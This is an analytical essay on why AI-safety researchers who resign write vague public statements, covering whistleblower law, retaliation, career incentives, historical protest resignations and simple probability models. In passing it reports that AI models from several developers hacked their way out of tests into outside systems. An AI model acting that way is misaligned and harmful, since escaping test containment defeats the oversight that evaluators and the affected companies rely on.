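A resignation statement is public, and the American laws give it almost no protection. The SEC's rule concerns contact with SEC staff. SB 53 lists disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company, and the federal bill would add Congress. None of the three lists statements to a newspaper or on X. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a promise of secrecy that would hide a serious danger, but the researcher would learn whether a court would do so only after publishing.

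Britain and the EU do protect some public disclosures. In Britain the researcher must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be publishing for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. One of these must also apply:

- They have already told the employer or a listed regulator substantially the same thing.
- They reasonably believe the employer will punish them if they tell either one.
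- No listed regulator covers the matter, and they reasonably believe the employer would hide or destroy the evidence.

The law does not require any of these last three alternatives when the failure is exceptionally serious. Someone who has first made a formal internal disclosure, as Andreas Kirsch did over Google's lifetime clause, may satisfy the first of the three. Section 43J of the Act voids any term of the worker's agreement that would prevent a qualifying disclosure, as IBTimes UK explains. This covers confidentiality terms as well as non-disparagement clauses.

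The EU directive protects people who go public after reporting to an authority that didn't take appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or achieve little.

For the skipped test, the results look roughly like this:

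| Law | Covers former employees? | Protects a report to a regulator? | Protects a public post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes | Only if the company may have misled investors | No |
| US trade-secret exception | Yes | No, because no law was broken | No |
| SB 53 | Not mentioned | Perhaps, if the danger is specific and catastrophic | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Yes | Probably, if the danger is specific | No |
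| EU directive | Yes | Perhaps, if the omission defeated the AI Act's purpose | Perhaps, on further conditions |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Probably, if a listed regulator covers it | Perhaps, on further conditions |

### Specific in private, vague in public

American law does favour researchers who are specific in private and vague in public. A regulator can't do much with "I lost confidence", and SB 53 requires a specific danger, so a private report should contain names, dates and documents. In a public post, each of those details adds legal risk, and the whistleblower laws offer no protection for including it. A careful lawyer might well advise a client to put the details in a report to the attorney general and leave them out of the post.

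Readers of the two paragraphs would not know that the ten pages existed. Kohn's statement about the SEC complaint didn't reveal how many clients he had or whether they still worked at OpenAI. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law, but from January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary each year. If the first summaries describe many serious reports, it will be more plausible that some people who made vague statements also filed detailed complaints.

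Some staff instead talk to reporters anonymously. The *Washington Post* article that Grassley cited included details about GPT-4o's testing that no OpenAI employee had put in a resignation statement. Anonymous sources have no more legal protection than people who sign their statements, but the company has to identify them first.

SB 53 can't have shaped most of the seven statements, because the five OpenAI authors published theirs before it passed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after it took effect but worked on pretraining, so he may not have been a covered employee. The law also doesn't pressure anyone to hint, since someone who has reported privately could stay silent in public or write about public facts in detail, as Zoë Hitzig did.

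### The "Right to Warn" letter and the case for secrecy

In June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Saunders. The four who still worked there signed anonymously.

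The letter's signers complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many AI risks were not yet regulated. The letter describes no incident at any company, as one would expect if confidentiality duties allowed opinions but not facts, though an open letter about principles might leave incidents out anyway.

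It made four demands of companies. They should not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested benefits. They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They should let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stay protected. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

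Anthropic's later promise about non-disparagement clauses partly meets the first demand. SB 53's anonymous channel partly meets the second, but its reports go only to people inside the company. No American law meets the third or fourth, and the British and EU rules on public disclosure come closest. If the invented company had accepted the third demand, the researcher could have written, without revealing a trade secret, "An executive cancelled our biological-weapons test to meet the launch date."

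Companies have good reasons for some of their secrecy. A description of how a company stores its model weights could help a spy steal them. A competitor could copy a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A detailed account of testing a model for help with biological weapons might show a malicious reader which questions get useful answers. Saunders accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and the letter's signers agreed not to release confidential information unnecessarily.

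These reasons apply much less to the fact that a test didn't happen. A competitor can't use that fact, and it doesn't explain how to make anything. A company could object that announcing it would encourage people to try the model, which is a fair point while the model remains untested. It could also argue that staff will stop speaking frankly in meetings if they expect what they say to be published later. That could be true, but the same argument would justify keeping nearly everything secret forever.

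SB 53 takes a more careful approach to the safety documents companies must publish. Companies may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Departing researchers could do much the same by writing "I disagreed with a decision about testing, and my confidentiality agreement stops me from describing it." Sharma's footnote about his two documents comes close to this and gives readers more information than the sentence it is attached to.

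### Researchers who gave details anyway

The main objection to this view is that several former employees have described how their companies worked without revealing anything a competitor could use. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. He thought those who left had been "individually giving up", without coordinating. Leike said his team had been short of computing power. Aschenbrenner described his memo and the formal warning.

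A strict confidentiality agreement could cover all of this. Kokotajlo's count is non-public information about personnel, like the sentence about forty-one team members in the earlier example. But an outsider could have made a rough estimate from people's online profiles, and suing him over it would have drawn far more attention to the departures. He had also refused OpenAI's exit agreement, so he was probably harder to deter than most.

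Departing researchers will give a headcount or describe a shortage, but they don't publish test results, internal documents or training methods. The strict version of the view, that they can publish opinions but no facts, is therefore wrong. They seem to treat the duty as a matter of degree. Beth Barnes counted confidentiality agreements among the bigger deterrents to criticism, but she didn't claim they were the only one.

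That milder version explains why Sharma withheld his documents and probably why so few statements include test results. It doesn't explain why authors leave out public facts. Leike, for example, didn't cite the public promise of computing power.

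## The view that they protect colleagues, reputation and future work

Beth Barnes signed OpenAI's secret exit agreement but didn't recall its financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She explained in a 2024 comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she had made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of her OpenAI equity, and that she sold all of it in 2023 to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest with her work at METR. She was "pretty sure" it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could stop her selling.

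Yet she also wrote that many researchers, herself included, had "felt restricted from honestly sharing their criticisms" with more than a few people they trusted. She blamed confidentiality agreements, companies' informal powers, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts instead of an advocacy group. The last two don't depend on a contract, so they could affect someone who owns no shares and has signed nothing. They might also explain why authors leave out public facts, which confidentiality duties don't cover.

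People who hold back for non-legal reasons wouldn't all leave out the same things. Someone protecting a friend would omit the friend's name but could still describe a company policy. Roughly, one would expect this:

| Reason for holding back | What the author would leave out | What the author could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship and loyalty | Colleagues' names and private conversations | Company policies |
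| Fear for those who stayed | Anything the company might blame on the author's old team | General warnings; facts already public |
| Wanting a job, funding or access to models | Anything that offends a future employer or looks like a leak | Warnings about AI in general |
| Wanting to look neutral | Blame and demands | Dry facts and measurements |
| Reluctance to accuse people who can't reply | Accusations against ordinary staff | Criticism of the company or its chief executive |

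### What a company can do without a contract

Informal retaliation is the harm a company can do to a critic without using a contract. Barnes's milder examples are a company becoming "a bit less excited to collaborate on research" or enforcing its confidentiality policies more strictly against the critic. Her more severe examples are firing the critic's colleagues and lying to other employees about the critic's conduct.

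Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company for a small organisation that tests models before release. The company normally gives this organisation four weeks with each new model. After the researcher publishes a detailed criticism of the company, it offers one week with the next model, saying that the schedule is tight. The company was never obliged to give four weeks, and the schedule may really be tight, so the researcher can't prove that the criticism led to the shorter testing period. The researcher's new colleagues also lose three weeks of testing, though they had no part in the criticism.

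This makes informal retaliation hard to document. Barnes described what companies can do but gave no example of a company doing it to her. Another commenter in the same thread wrote that Sam Altman appeared to have tried to remove Helen Toner from OpenAI's board because she had criticised the company in a policy paper. Toner was a board member, not a departing researcher, but an ordinary researcher who believed this account would have reason to be careful.

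More recently, Sofia Liguori said her colleagues at Google DeepMind feared retaliation. In *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, Paul quotes Andreas Kirsch, who also wrote that staff there were "scared to speak out about AI safety and its uses in warfare". But Kirsch blamed employment contracts that forbid public criticism. Google's British staff faced both the contract and informal pressure, so we can't tell from their fear which mattered more.

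Fear of informal retaliation could explain why an author leaves out a damaging fact that is already public, since a company may resent a reminder almost as much as a leak. That fear doesn't explain very well why someone would criticise the company harshly but omit the details. Jan Leike's line about "shiny products" must have annoyed OpenAI's leaders, and mentioning the computing power they had publicly promised his team probably wouldn't have made them much angrier.

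Barnes liked a remedy suggested by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. A company would mark certain public statements as ones that employees may anonymously qualify or contradict, and would display their comments alongside. She thought this would suit promises to pause development at a given level of capability until a given safeguard is ready. An employee who knew that the safeguard wasn't ready could say so without the company knowing whom to punish. If only five people worked on the safeguard, though, the company might guess who had commented.

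### Friends, and colleagues who stay

None of the seven statements compared earlier blames a named person for a decision, which is what one would expect if the authors were protecting friends. But friendship gives an author much less reason to leave out what the company did. René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security at Google, resigned in June 2026 over the company's work with the US military. He wasn't an AI safety researcher, but his farewell letter shows that someone can be specific without naming anyone. In the passages Paul quotes, he blames "Google management" for having "quietly abandoned" its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because of the energy AI models use, and for signing military deals.

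Rosie Campbell and Mrinank Sharma left out the decisions as well as the names. Friendship could still explain part of this, because in a small team a decision can identify the person who made it. If a researcher writes that someone cancelled a test, and only one manager had the authority to cancel it, everyone who worked there knows who it was. Describing a company-wide decision, such as a change in safety spending, wouldn't expose a friend in this way.

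A researcher may also worry that the company will punish those who stayed, or stop listening to them. A safety team that wants to delay a launch has to persuade executives, which it can do only if they keep inviting it to meetings. If a former member publishes what was said at the last meeting, the executives might invite fewer people to the next one. Leavers would therefore have good reason to keep quiet about internal arguments if they think the team still has influence, and should be more willing to describe those arguments if they think it has already lost that influence. Leike's thread fits this pattern, since he complained that his team had been struggling and was also more specific than most, but a single case is weak evidence.

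Reluctance to accuse people who can't reply differs from friendship, because it would also protect a colleague the author dislikes. If a former colleague accuses a current employee on X, the employee usually can't answer in detail because they have a confidentiality duty too. A chief executive can reply directly or through a spokesperson, as when OpenAI disputed Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal. So an author who cared mainly about fairness would spare a junior manager but could still name the executive responsible. The seven authors don't blame executives by name either, so fairness doesn't explain why they leave names out.

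### The next job, and the wish to look neutral

The field is small enough that many former employees still have to deal with the company they left. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* originally raised concerns about nine former OpenAI staff who had gone on to work in safety testing or AI policy. As of mid-2024, they worked in these places:

| Type of employer | Former OpenAI staff |
|---|---|
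| Government bodies | Bilva Chandra (the US standards agency NIST), Paul Christiano (US AI Safety Institute), Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung (UK AI Safety Institute) |
| Independent organisations that test AI models | Beth Barnes and Chris Painter (METR), Charlotte Stix (Apollo Research) |
| A rival AI company | Jack Clark (Anthropic) |
| A public-service organisation | Remco Zwetsloot (Horizon Institute for Public Service) |

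These people were chosen in the proposal because of their jobs, so the table doesn't show where a typical departing researcher goes. It does show why goodwill can matter after a resignation, because an outside tester normally needs the company's permission to study a model before its release.

Of the seven authors, Leike and John Schulman both went to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever started an AI company. A rival may not mind criticism of OpenAI, but it would probably be reluctant to hire someone who publishes internal arguments, because that person might publish the rival's arguments next. Researchers who want another job at an AI company therefore have a reason to leave out the same things their confidentiality agreements forbid them to reveal. It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether someone is keeping a promise or wants to be seen as a person who keeps promises. Barnes, who wanted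 AI companies to see her as someone who keeps her agreements, was probably doing both.

Of the vaguer authors, Sharma was apparently thinking of studying poetry, and Jacob Coxon said he was leaving the AI industry altogether, according to The Next Web. If they meant it, they didn't need another AI company's goodwill, yet neither described an incident at Anthropic. They may have wanted to be able to return, but neither has said so.

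A wish to look neutral is easier to document. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in the canary thread that people with a leading role in AI policy or safety testing usually have an extra reason not to criticise AI companies publicly, "to avoid being seen as partisan". He disclosed that he had a financial interest in OpenAI and had been under one of its agreements until recently. Another commenter accepted the general point but replied that such people sometimes have to speak, and that a hidden personal incentive to stay silent would then matter a great deal. Hilton agreed that his first comment had been too strong and called OpenAI's wide use of the agreements "highly inappropriate".

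He also gave reasons why so few people had announced their release from the agreements. Some were still working out what they wanted to say. Most didn't want to associate themselves publicly with a controversy, and most weren't inclined to disparage a former employer anyway.

The wish to look neutral doesn't explain the vagueness of the best-known resignation statements well, because they contain plenty of alarm and few facts. A researcher who wanted to be a trusted expert would give facts without blame, perhaps noting how long the tests lasted without calling anyone reckless. Someone hoping to be hired as an impartial examiner probably wouldn't write "The world is in peril." The wish to look neutral probably better explains why other researchers leave with two friendly lines or no statement at all.

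### Why officials leave governments quietly

People worried about quiet resignations long before AI companies existed. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people put off leaving and try harder to improve things from inside. Their complaints carry more weight if managers think they might otherwise leave.

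Hirschman argued that when an organisation affects everyone, members or not, leaving it should mean resigning under protest and fighting it from outside. Parents who take their child out of a bad state school, for example, still live among the people that school educates. A researcher who believes AI could kill everyone is in the same position, because changing jobs doesn't remove the danger. By Hirschman's reasoning they should protest publicly when they leave, so a vague statement from them is more puzzling than one from somebody who left out of boredom. They may still hope that the colleagues who stayed can change the company, and think that a public fight would make this harder.

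In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied what happened to officials who resigned in public protest. They surveyed twentieth-century resignations from the American government and compared them with British ones. According to Shapiro's *Book Review* (1976), they counted a resignation as a protest if the official's public criticism was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" and came between six months before the resignation and two years after it.

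Leike's and Coxon's threads would count as protests under this definition. Sharma's letter was loud and attributable but not clear enough to count, though he has until February 2028 to meet the definition.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet leavers who regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

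Americans who resigned in public protest were also less likely to return to government in any job. 11.8% of them did, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly. Weisband and Franck concluded that so few officials protested publicly because Washington punished those who did.

The American figures may rest on a very small number of protesters. Shapiro gives only percentages, but the smallest group that would produce both 3% and 11.8% is 34 people, of whom four returned and one regained an equal or higher post. That would imply about 390 resignations in all. With a group that small, the 3% is unreliable, because one more person regaining such a post would have doubled it. The difference in overall return rates is more reliable. If the 34 protesters had returned as often as those who left quietly, about twelve would have returned instead of four.

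Shapiro doubted that the statistics proved a career penalty. A protester might have stayed out of government because a different administration had taken over, or because they no longer wanted a government job. He also thought that a quiet resignation could be principled, as when Dean Acheson left the Roosevelt administration in 1933 after a dispute over economic policy. In Shapiro's account, Acheson believed that Americans had elected Roosevelt to make such decisions, and that he had no right to cripple the policy with a sensational public debate. A safety researcher could feel the same about a company's leaders, even though they were not elected.

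JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017) still cited the book's warning that anyone who hopes to work at a high level in Washington again should not resign in protest. The Intercept (2017) recalled that Anthony Lake and other aides to Henry Kissinger quit over the invasion of Cambodia in 1970 without making their reasons public. Lake became President Clinton's national security adviser in 1993.

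Many officials ignore the advice. In *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, Clark (2022) counted more than one hundred principled resignations during the first Trump administration. The watchdog group CREW found about 70 public ones in the early months of the second, in *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*. Neither count shows how many others left quietly or what happened to the protesters' careers.

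Weisband and Franck attributed the British results partly to Parliament, where a minister who resigns from the cabinet keeps a seat and so still has a job and somewhere to speak. Departing AI researchers rarely have an equivalent, but they do have a choice of rival employers, which American officials lacked. Leike criticised OpenAI harshly in May 2024 and had joined Anthropic by the end of the month. Public criticism may therefore damage AI researchers' careers less than it damaged those of officials in Washington, at least when a rival wants to hire them.

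Anthony Eden's statement on resigning as British foreign secretary in 1938 looks much like a modern one. He publicly condemned Neville Chamberlain's policy but, as Shapiro notes, did not mention the incident that had made him leave, Chamberlain's rejection of a secret diplomatic approach from President Roosevelt. If British officials who resigned in protest did return to office as often as those who left quietly, the secrecy of Roosevelt's approach explains Eden's omission better than fear for his career does.

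### Two people who spoke up and stayed

Within about a day of Coxon's resignation in September 2026, two people who lead safety research teams at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of his warning. This counts against the view that fear of the company made people vague, because current employees should then be the most careful.

Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. His full post, in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), also includes the line "I believe Anthropic is trying its best". Coxon had written that Anthropic wasn't acting responsibly, so Hubinger agreed with him about the danger and about what staff believe, but not about the company's conduct.

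Marks wrote in a longer thread, posted in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. He said researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no method that reliably makes the systems pursue the right goals. The plan, insofar as there is one, is to make each generation of AI good enough to align the next one better than people can align today's. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. In Hirschman's terms, this is a case for staying and using one's voice.

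These posts are weaker counter-evidence than they look. Neither man reported a failure inside Anthropic. Marks mentioned only incidents that the press had already covered, in which AI systems "from multiple developers" had hacked their way out of tests and into real companies. Axios took the warnings seriously but called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

Warning about extinction also seems to carry little risk at Anthropic. Marks wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies by Lichtenberg's count, and over 1,300 by Nolan's, signed an open letter asking for tools to slow AI development deliberately. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so an employee who said something similar in September was mostly agreeing with company leaders. A current employee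 who described a skipped test or a misleading safety report would be much better evidence that people can be specific without suffering for it.

But Marks did name the source of the pressure, which Sharma had left out. He wrote that developers carry on despite the danger because of "commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals. He posted this on X under his own name while he worked at Anthropic. Mentioning commercial incentives in Sharma's letter would hardly have hurt a colleague or offended a future employer.

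## The view that nothing specific is being withheld

A non-disparagement clause, company shares or loyalty to friends can keep a researcher from describing an incident only if there was one. Some researchers may have written vaguely because their reasons for leaving were general. Their statements would then be complete, even if readers find them unsatisfying.

### Leaving over a forecast

Jacob Coxon is the best documented case, because he gave many interviews after he resigned. In his thread he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing and of not acting responsibly, yet he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he didn't believe it was currently cutting corners on safety. He also reportedly told CNN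 that today's AI does not yet threaten civilisation.

These remarks are compatible with the thread, though they sound like a retreat from it. Someone can believe that a company follows all its own safety rules and still acts irresponsibly by building something nobody knows how to control. The lines Fortune (2026) quoted from his posts are mostly about the future, such as "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything". A researcher who leaves for that reason has no specific violation, such as a skipped test, to report.

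His story also stayed much the same. In The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he told the news agency AFP that he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. He said it could compress decades of progress into months and lead to "potentially highly dangerous" systems by the end of 2027. He gave the interview on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than ten weeks after he resigned. He'd had plenty of chances by then to describe an incident inside Anthropic, but he was still giving a forecast.

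Steven Adler's complaint was also about where AI development was heading. Nolan reported that the race he criticised involved global superpowers as well as companies, so no single decision at OpenAI would have proved him right or wrong. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, drew the clearest distinction between present and future risk. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low" and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

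But some of the evidence behind a forecast may be private. On *The Daily Show* in October, Coxon said that Anthropic's internal forecasts for models due early the next year had helped alarm him, according to RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026). He also said that people at Anthropic ask whether a model trained "in one year" could take over the world, and that for now they answer, with some hedging, that it probably couldn't. RadarOnline is a gossip site summarising a television interview, so the wording may be loose. If the summary is right, Coxon had more specific grounds for his warning than he gave in September.

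Coxon's favorable account of Anthropic is also limited, because he had been there for four months and worked on pretraining, so he may have missed things. Gonzales reports that in August, after disclosing three cases in which its models had broken into an outside system during testing, Anthropic found a fourth. It described the fourth case in an assessment dated 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. Nothing suggests that he knew about it, and an accident in testing isn't the same as compromising safety to beat a rival. But a company may still have problems to disclose even if a departing researcher isn't withholding anything.

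### Small disappointments and personal reasons

Suppose a safety team asks for a five-week test and gets four weeks. It asks for two more engineers and gets one. A report on a minor flaw comes out a month late. Each decision is defensible, but after twenty like these, a researcher on the team no longer trusts the company's promises and resigns. Complaining publicly about the lost week would make the researcher look petty, and the company could easily justify that decision. "I lost confidence in the leadership" would be a fair summary of what happened.

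Mrinank Sharma's "constantly" and the "shifts" that unsettled Rosie Campbell both fit this pattern. Nathan Lambert, an outside observer who writes the newsletter Interconnects, similarly thinks the frontier companies "continually seem underwater" in the work they feel they should be doing. He notes that OpenAI's models misbehaved over months before the company fully understood the problem. Someone on an overworked team might struggle to say which day things went wrong.

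This view explains why the statements don't describe a single major incident, but not why they give no examples at all, since a researcher who had twenty small disappointments could mention two of them.

Researchers may also leave because they no longer think they are helping. The Algorithmic Bridge, another newsletter, phrases the question as "if I can't do anything to help, what am I doing here?" Coxon seems to have asked himself something similar. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he raised his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety job there, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". By November he was less sure. In NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, which covers an event at Stanford University, he says he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back to an AI company. Someone who had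 discovered a cover-up would be unlikely to talk like that. However, his thread did not include what he had told his bosses or how they answered, and Jan Leike left a similar gap.

Other reasons are personal. Sharma's letter includes the line "I've achieved what I wanted to here", which most coverage passed over to focus on his warning that the world is in peril. Tech Brew (2026) listed him among people who were "loud quitting", though he planned to study poetry and become "invisible". Someone who says they have finished what they came to do and want a different life has given a complete reason for leaving, even if they also have concerns about the world.

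John Schulman gave a more ordinary reason for leaving OpenAI, which was that he wanted to return to hands-on technical work. He denied that a lack of support for alignment research had driven him out. His colleagues were the first to read that denial, and many of them would have known if it was false. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* records that he left Anthropic as well about six months later, for what he called "another opportunity that I found extremely compelling". Fortune (2025) reported that he was joining the start-up of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. He was polite about both companies, and two departures so close together look like the moves of someone choosing between projects.

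Schulman might have been polite whatever his reasons for leaving, since he was joining a rival and would keep meeting the same people. His denial rules out only one reason for his departure. But it is a definite claim about OpenAI, and readers who assume every departure hides a scandal have to explain why he volunteered it.

A farewell written for colleagues, such as Campbell's, is slightly different, because there may be a specific event behind it that its first readers already knew about. She could have added an explanation for outsiders when she published it, but people don't usually do that with farewells.

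### The sceptics' charge

Some critics also doubt that the researchers have anything specific in mind, and think less of them as a result. They argue that general warnings attract attention and that nobody can check them.

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) called Coxon's post "vague, with no proof". She wanted emails and screenshots, the names of leaders who should step down, and projects that someone could shut down. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted it would result in "terrible policy". She also quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" because he had revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public. Seven months earlier, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can’t Hack It*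 had called Sharma's letter "alarmist yet vague" and pointed out that he declined to comment to Forbes.

Coxon's critics don't quite agree with each other. Forlini and Lorenz write as if he had evidence of negligence and didn't share it. Krietzberg describes a post about ideas, which Coxon might have written without any such evidence. If Coxon really saw no compromise at Anthropic, he had no screenshots of one to publish.

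Coxon's answer to Lorenz supports Krietzberg's description. In Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, he says people need only "look at the public statements of the CEOs" to see why "doomer" is the wrong word. Gizmodo adds that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. This is a good defence against the charge of hiding something, though it leaves him open to the charge of adding little.

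The claim about attention is partly right. Lambert writes that "fear sells", and that Coxon arranged an exclusive with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Yet Lambert believes that Coxon was sincere and that nobody involved expected the post to spread so widely. Vagueness doesn't guarantee an audience, since Sharma's letter had far fewer views than Leike's more detailed thread.

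A huge audience is little evidence of whether a warning is true. Lichtenberg borrows the term "availability cascade" from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who used it to describe how a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and this can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one.

Axios reports a harsher charge from critics, that Anthropic and OpenAI encourage alarm to hype their products, raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. Axios answers that the dozens of insiders its reporters had talked to over several months sounded increasingly frightened. That is decent evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere people often make bad forecasts. The charge also fits Coxon poorly, since he left with no equity in Anthropic. He kept his OpenAI shares, however, and it was only after people ridiculed him for this that he promised to donate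 their whole value to AI safety organisations.

*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* tries to show how he could have been more specific without revealing a secret. Newport, the computer scientist who wrote it, thinks that when Anthropic's staff say "AI could kill all humans" they mean one narrow kind of system. It is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. It has hacking tools and few safety checks, and it runs for days without supervision. He argues that companies could stop building such systems at almost no cost to their projected revenue.

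Newport makes a vague warning much easier to act on, without using inside information. But he was guessing at what Hubinger meant, and Hubinger's own explanation was about superintelligence, which Newport doesn't believe such systems can reach on their own. Coxon's later demand was just as definite. He told AFP that "Anthropic should refuse to do RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and accused it of planning to start as early as 2027. Outsiders can eventually check whether it did, and they can check his forecast at the end of that year, although the word "potentially" makes the forecast less definite.

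Forlini herself saw one advantage in the lack of detail, which is that other researchers may find it easier to say they are uncomfortable if nobody expects them to prove anything.

### Why saying little seems to mean something

People were suspicious of these statements partly because they applied the ordinary expectations of conversation to them. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker to say as much as the purpose of the conversation requires. If the speaker says less, listeners assume there is a reason and try to work it out.

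In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher says only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. Anyone reading this will conclude that the teacher thinks the student is no good at philosophy. A reader may likewise feel that Sharma avoided saying something worse when he wrote of "pressures to set aside what matters most" in his letter.

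However, Grice also describes someone who asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." The natural conclusion is that the speaker doesn't know which town. Similarly, Coxon may have said that neither company was acting responsibly, without giving an example from inside either one, because he had no better example. Grice notes that speakers can also openly refuse to cooperate by saying that their lips are sealed, which is roughly what Sharma did in his footnote about the two documents.

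Grice's argument explains why readers look for a reason, but not which reason they should pick. The argument also depends on what the text is for. A letter of reference is supposed to assess the candidate, but readers don't expect a goodbye to colleagues to be a report to a regulator.

### When silence means there is nothing to tell

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in separate 1981 papers on sellers who know more than buyers about what they are selling. Economists call their result "unravelling", and it is easiest to see with a few invented used cars.

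Five sellers have cars worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. Each has an honest inspection report and can show it for free, and the buyers know this. If nobody shows a report, buyers can't tell the cars apart and will pay the average, $3,000. The owners of the two best cars can get more than that, so they show theirs. The three remaining cars are worth $2,000 on average, so the owner of the $3,000 car now has a reason to show a report too. That leaves two cars with an average value of $1,500, and the owner of the better one does the same. Only the owner of the worst car stays silent, so buyers can infer that a car without a report is worth $1,000.

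Among researchers who resign, those with the most serious complaints gain the most from speaking. Suppose they could all speak without penalty and prove what they said, and wanted the public to know how bad things were. A researcher who had watched an executive cancel a biological-weapons test would say so. Readers would then assume that the others had milder complaints, so the researcher with the next most serious one would have a reason to describe it. Eventually, only those with nothing more to tell would still be writing vague statements.

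These conditions don't hold for departing researchers. They can lose money or friends by speaking, or be sued. They may have no proof of what someone said in a meeting. And while the buyers in the example know that every seller has a report, readers often can't tell whether a researcher ever knew anything important.

Restrictions on speech do more damage when they are secret. If readers know who has promised not to speak, they can ignore those people's silence and still learn something from everyone else's. OpenAI's exit agreement was secret, so readers couldn't tell who was bound by it, and even the silence of people who were free to speak stopped being informative.

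### What a vague statement does to the odds

Some invented numbers show how much a reader can learn from vagueness alone. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an author knows of a failure the company hasn't disclosed, and that authors who don't know of one write a vague statement 60% of the time. The rest of the time, they write a plain goodbye or, like Zoë Hitzig, argue from public facts.

Authors who do know of a failure behave differently depending on whether they can talk about it. If they are gagged, 80% of them write a vague statement. If they are free, only 30% do, because most describe what happened. For 1,000 authors of each kind, the arithmetic is:

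| | Gagged | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Know of a failure and are vague | 240 | 90 |
| Know of none and are vague | 420 | 420 |
| All vague authors | 660 | 510 |
| Share of vague authors who know of a failure | 36% | 18% |

Among gagged authors, 80% of the 300 who know of a failure write vague statements, as do 60% of the 700 who don't. That makes 240 and 420 vague statements, so about 36% of the 660 come from authors who know of a failure. A vague statement from a gagged author should therefore raise a reader's suspicion only a little, from 30% to about 36%. One from a free author should lower it to about 18%, or 90 out of 510. This is a weak form of unravelling. If free authors who knew of a failure always described it, the 18% would fall to zero.

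If k is the starting chance that a researcher knows something specific, a is the chance that someone who knows is vague, and b is the chance that someone who doesn't know is vague, then the chance that a vague researcher knows something specific is ka / (ka + (1 − k)b). Vagueness should increase suspicion when a is larger than b and leave it unchanged when they are equal.

Suppose half the authors are gagged, whether or not they know of a failure, and readers can't tell which half. Of the authors who know of one, 55% are then vague, the average of 80% and 30%. The chance that a vague author knows of a failure is now 165 out of 585, or about 28%. This is close to the 30% the reader started with, so the reader has learned almost nothing. They would have learned more from a vague statement if they had known its author was free to speak.

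The results also depend on the other inputs. Each row below changes one number and leaves the rest alone:

| What changes | Gagged | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 18% |
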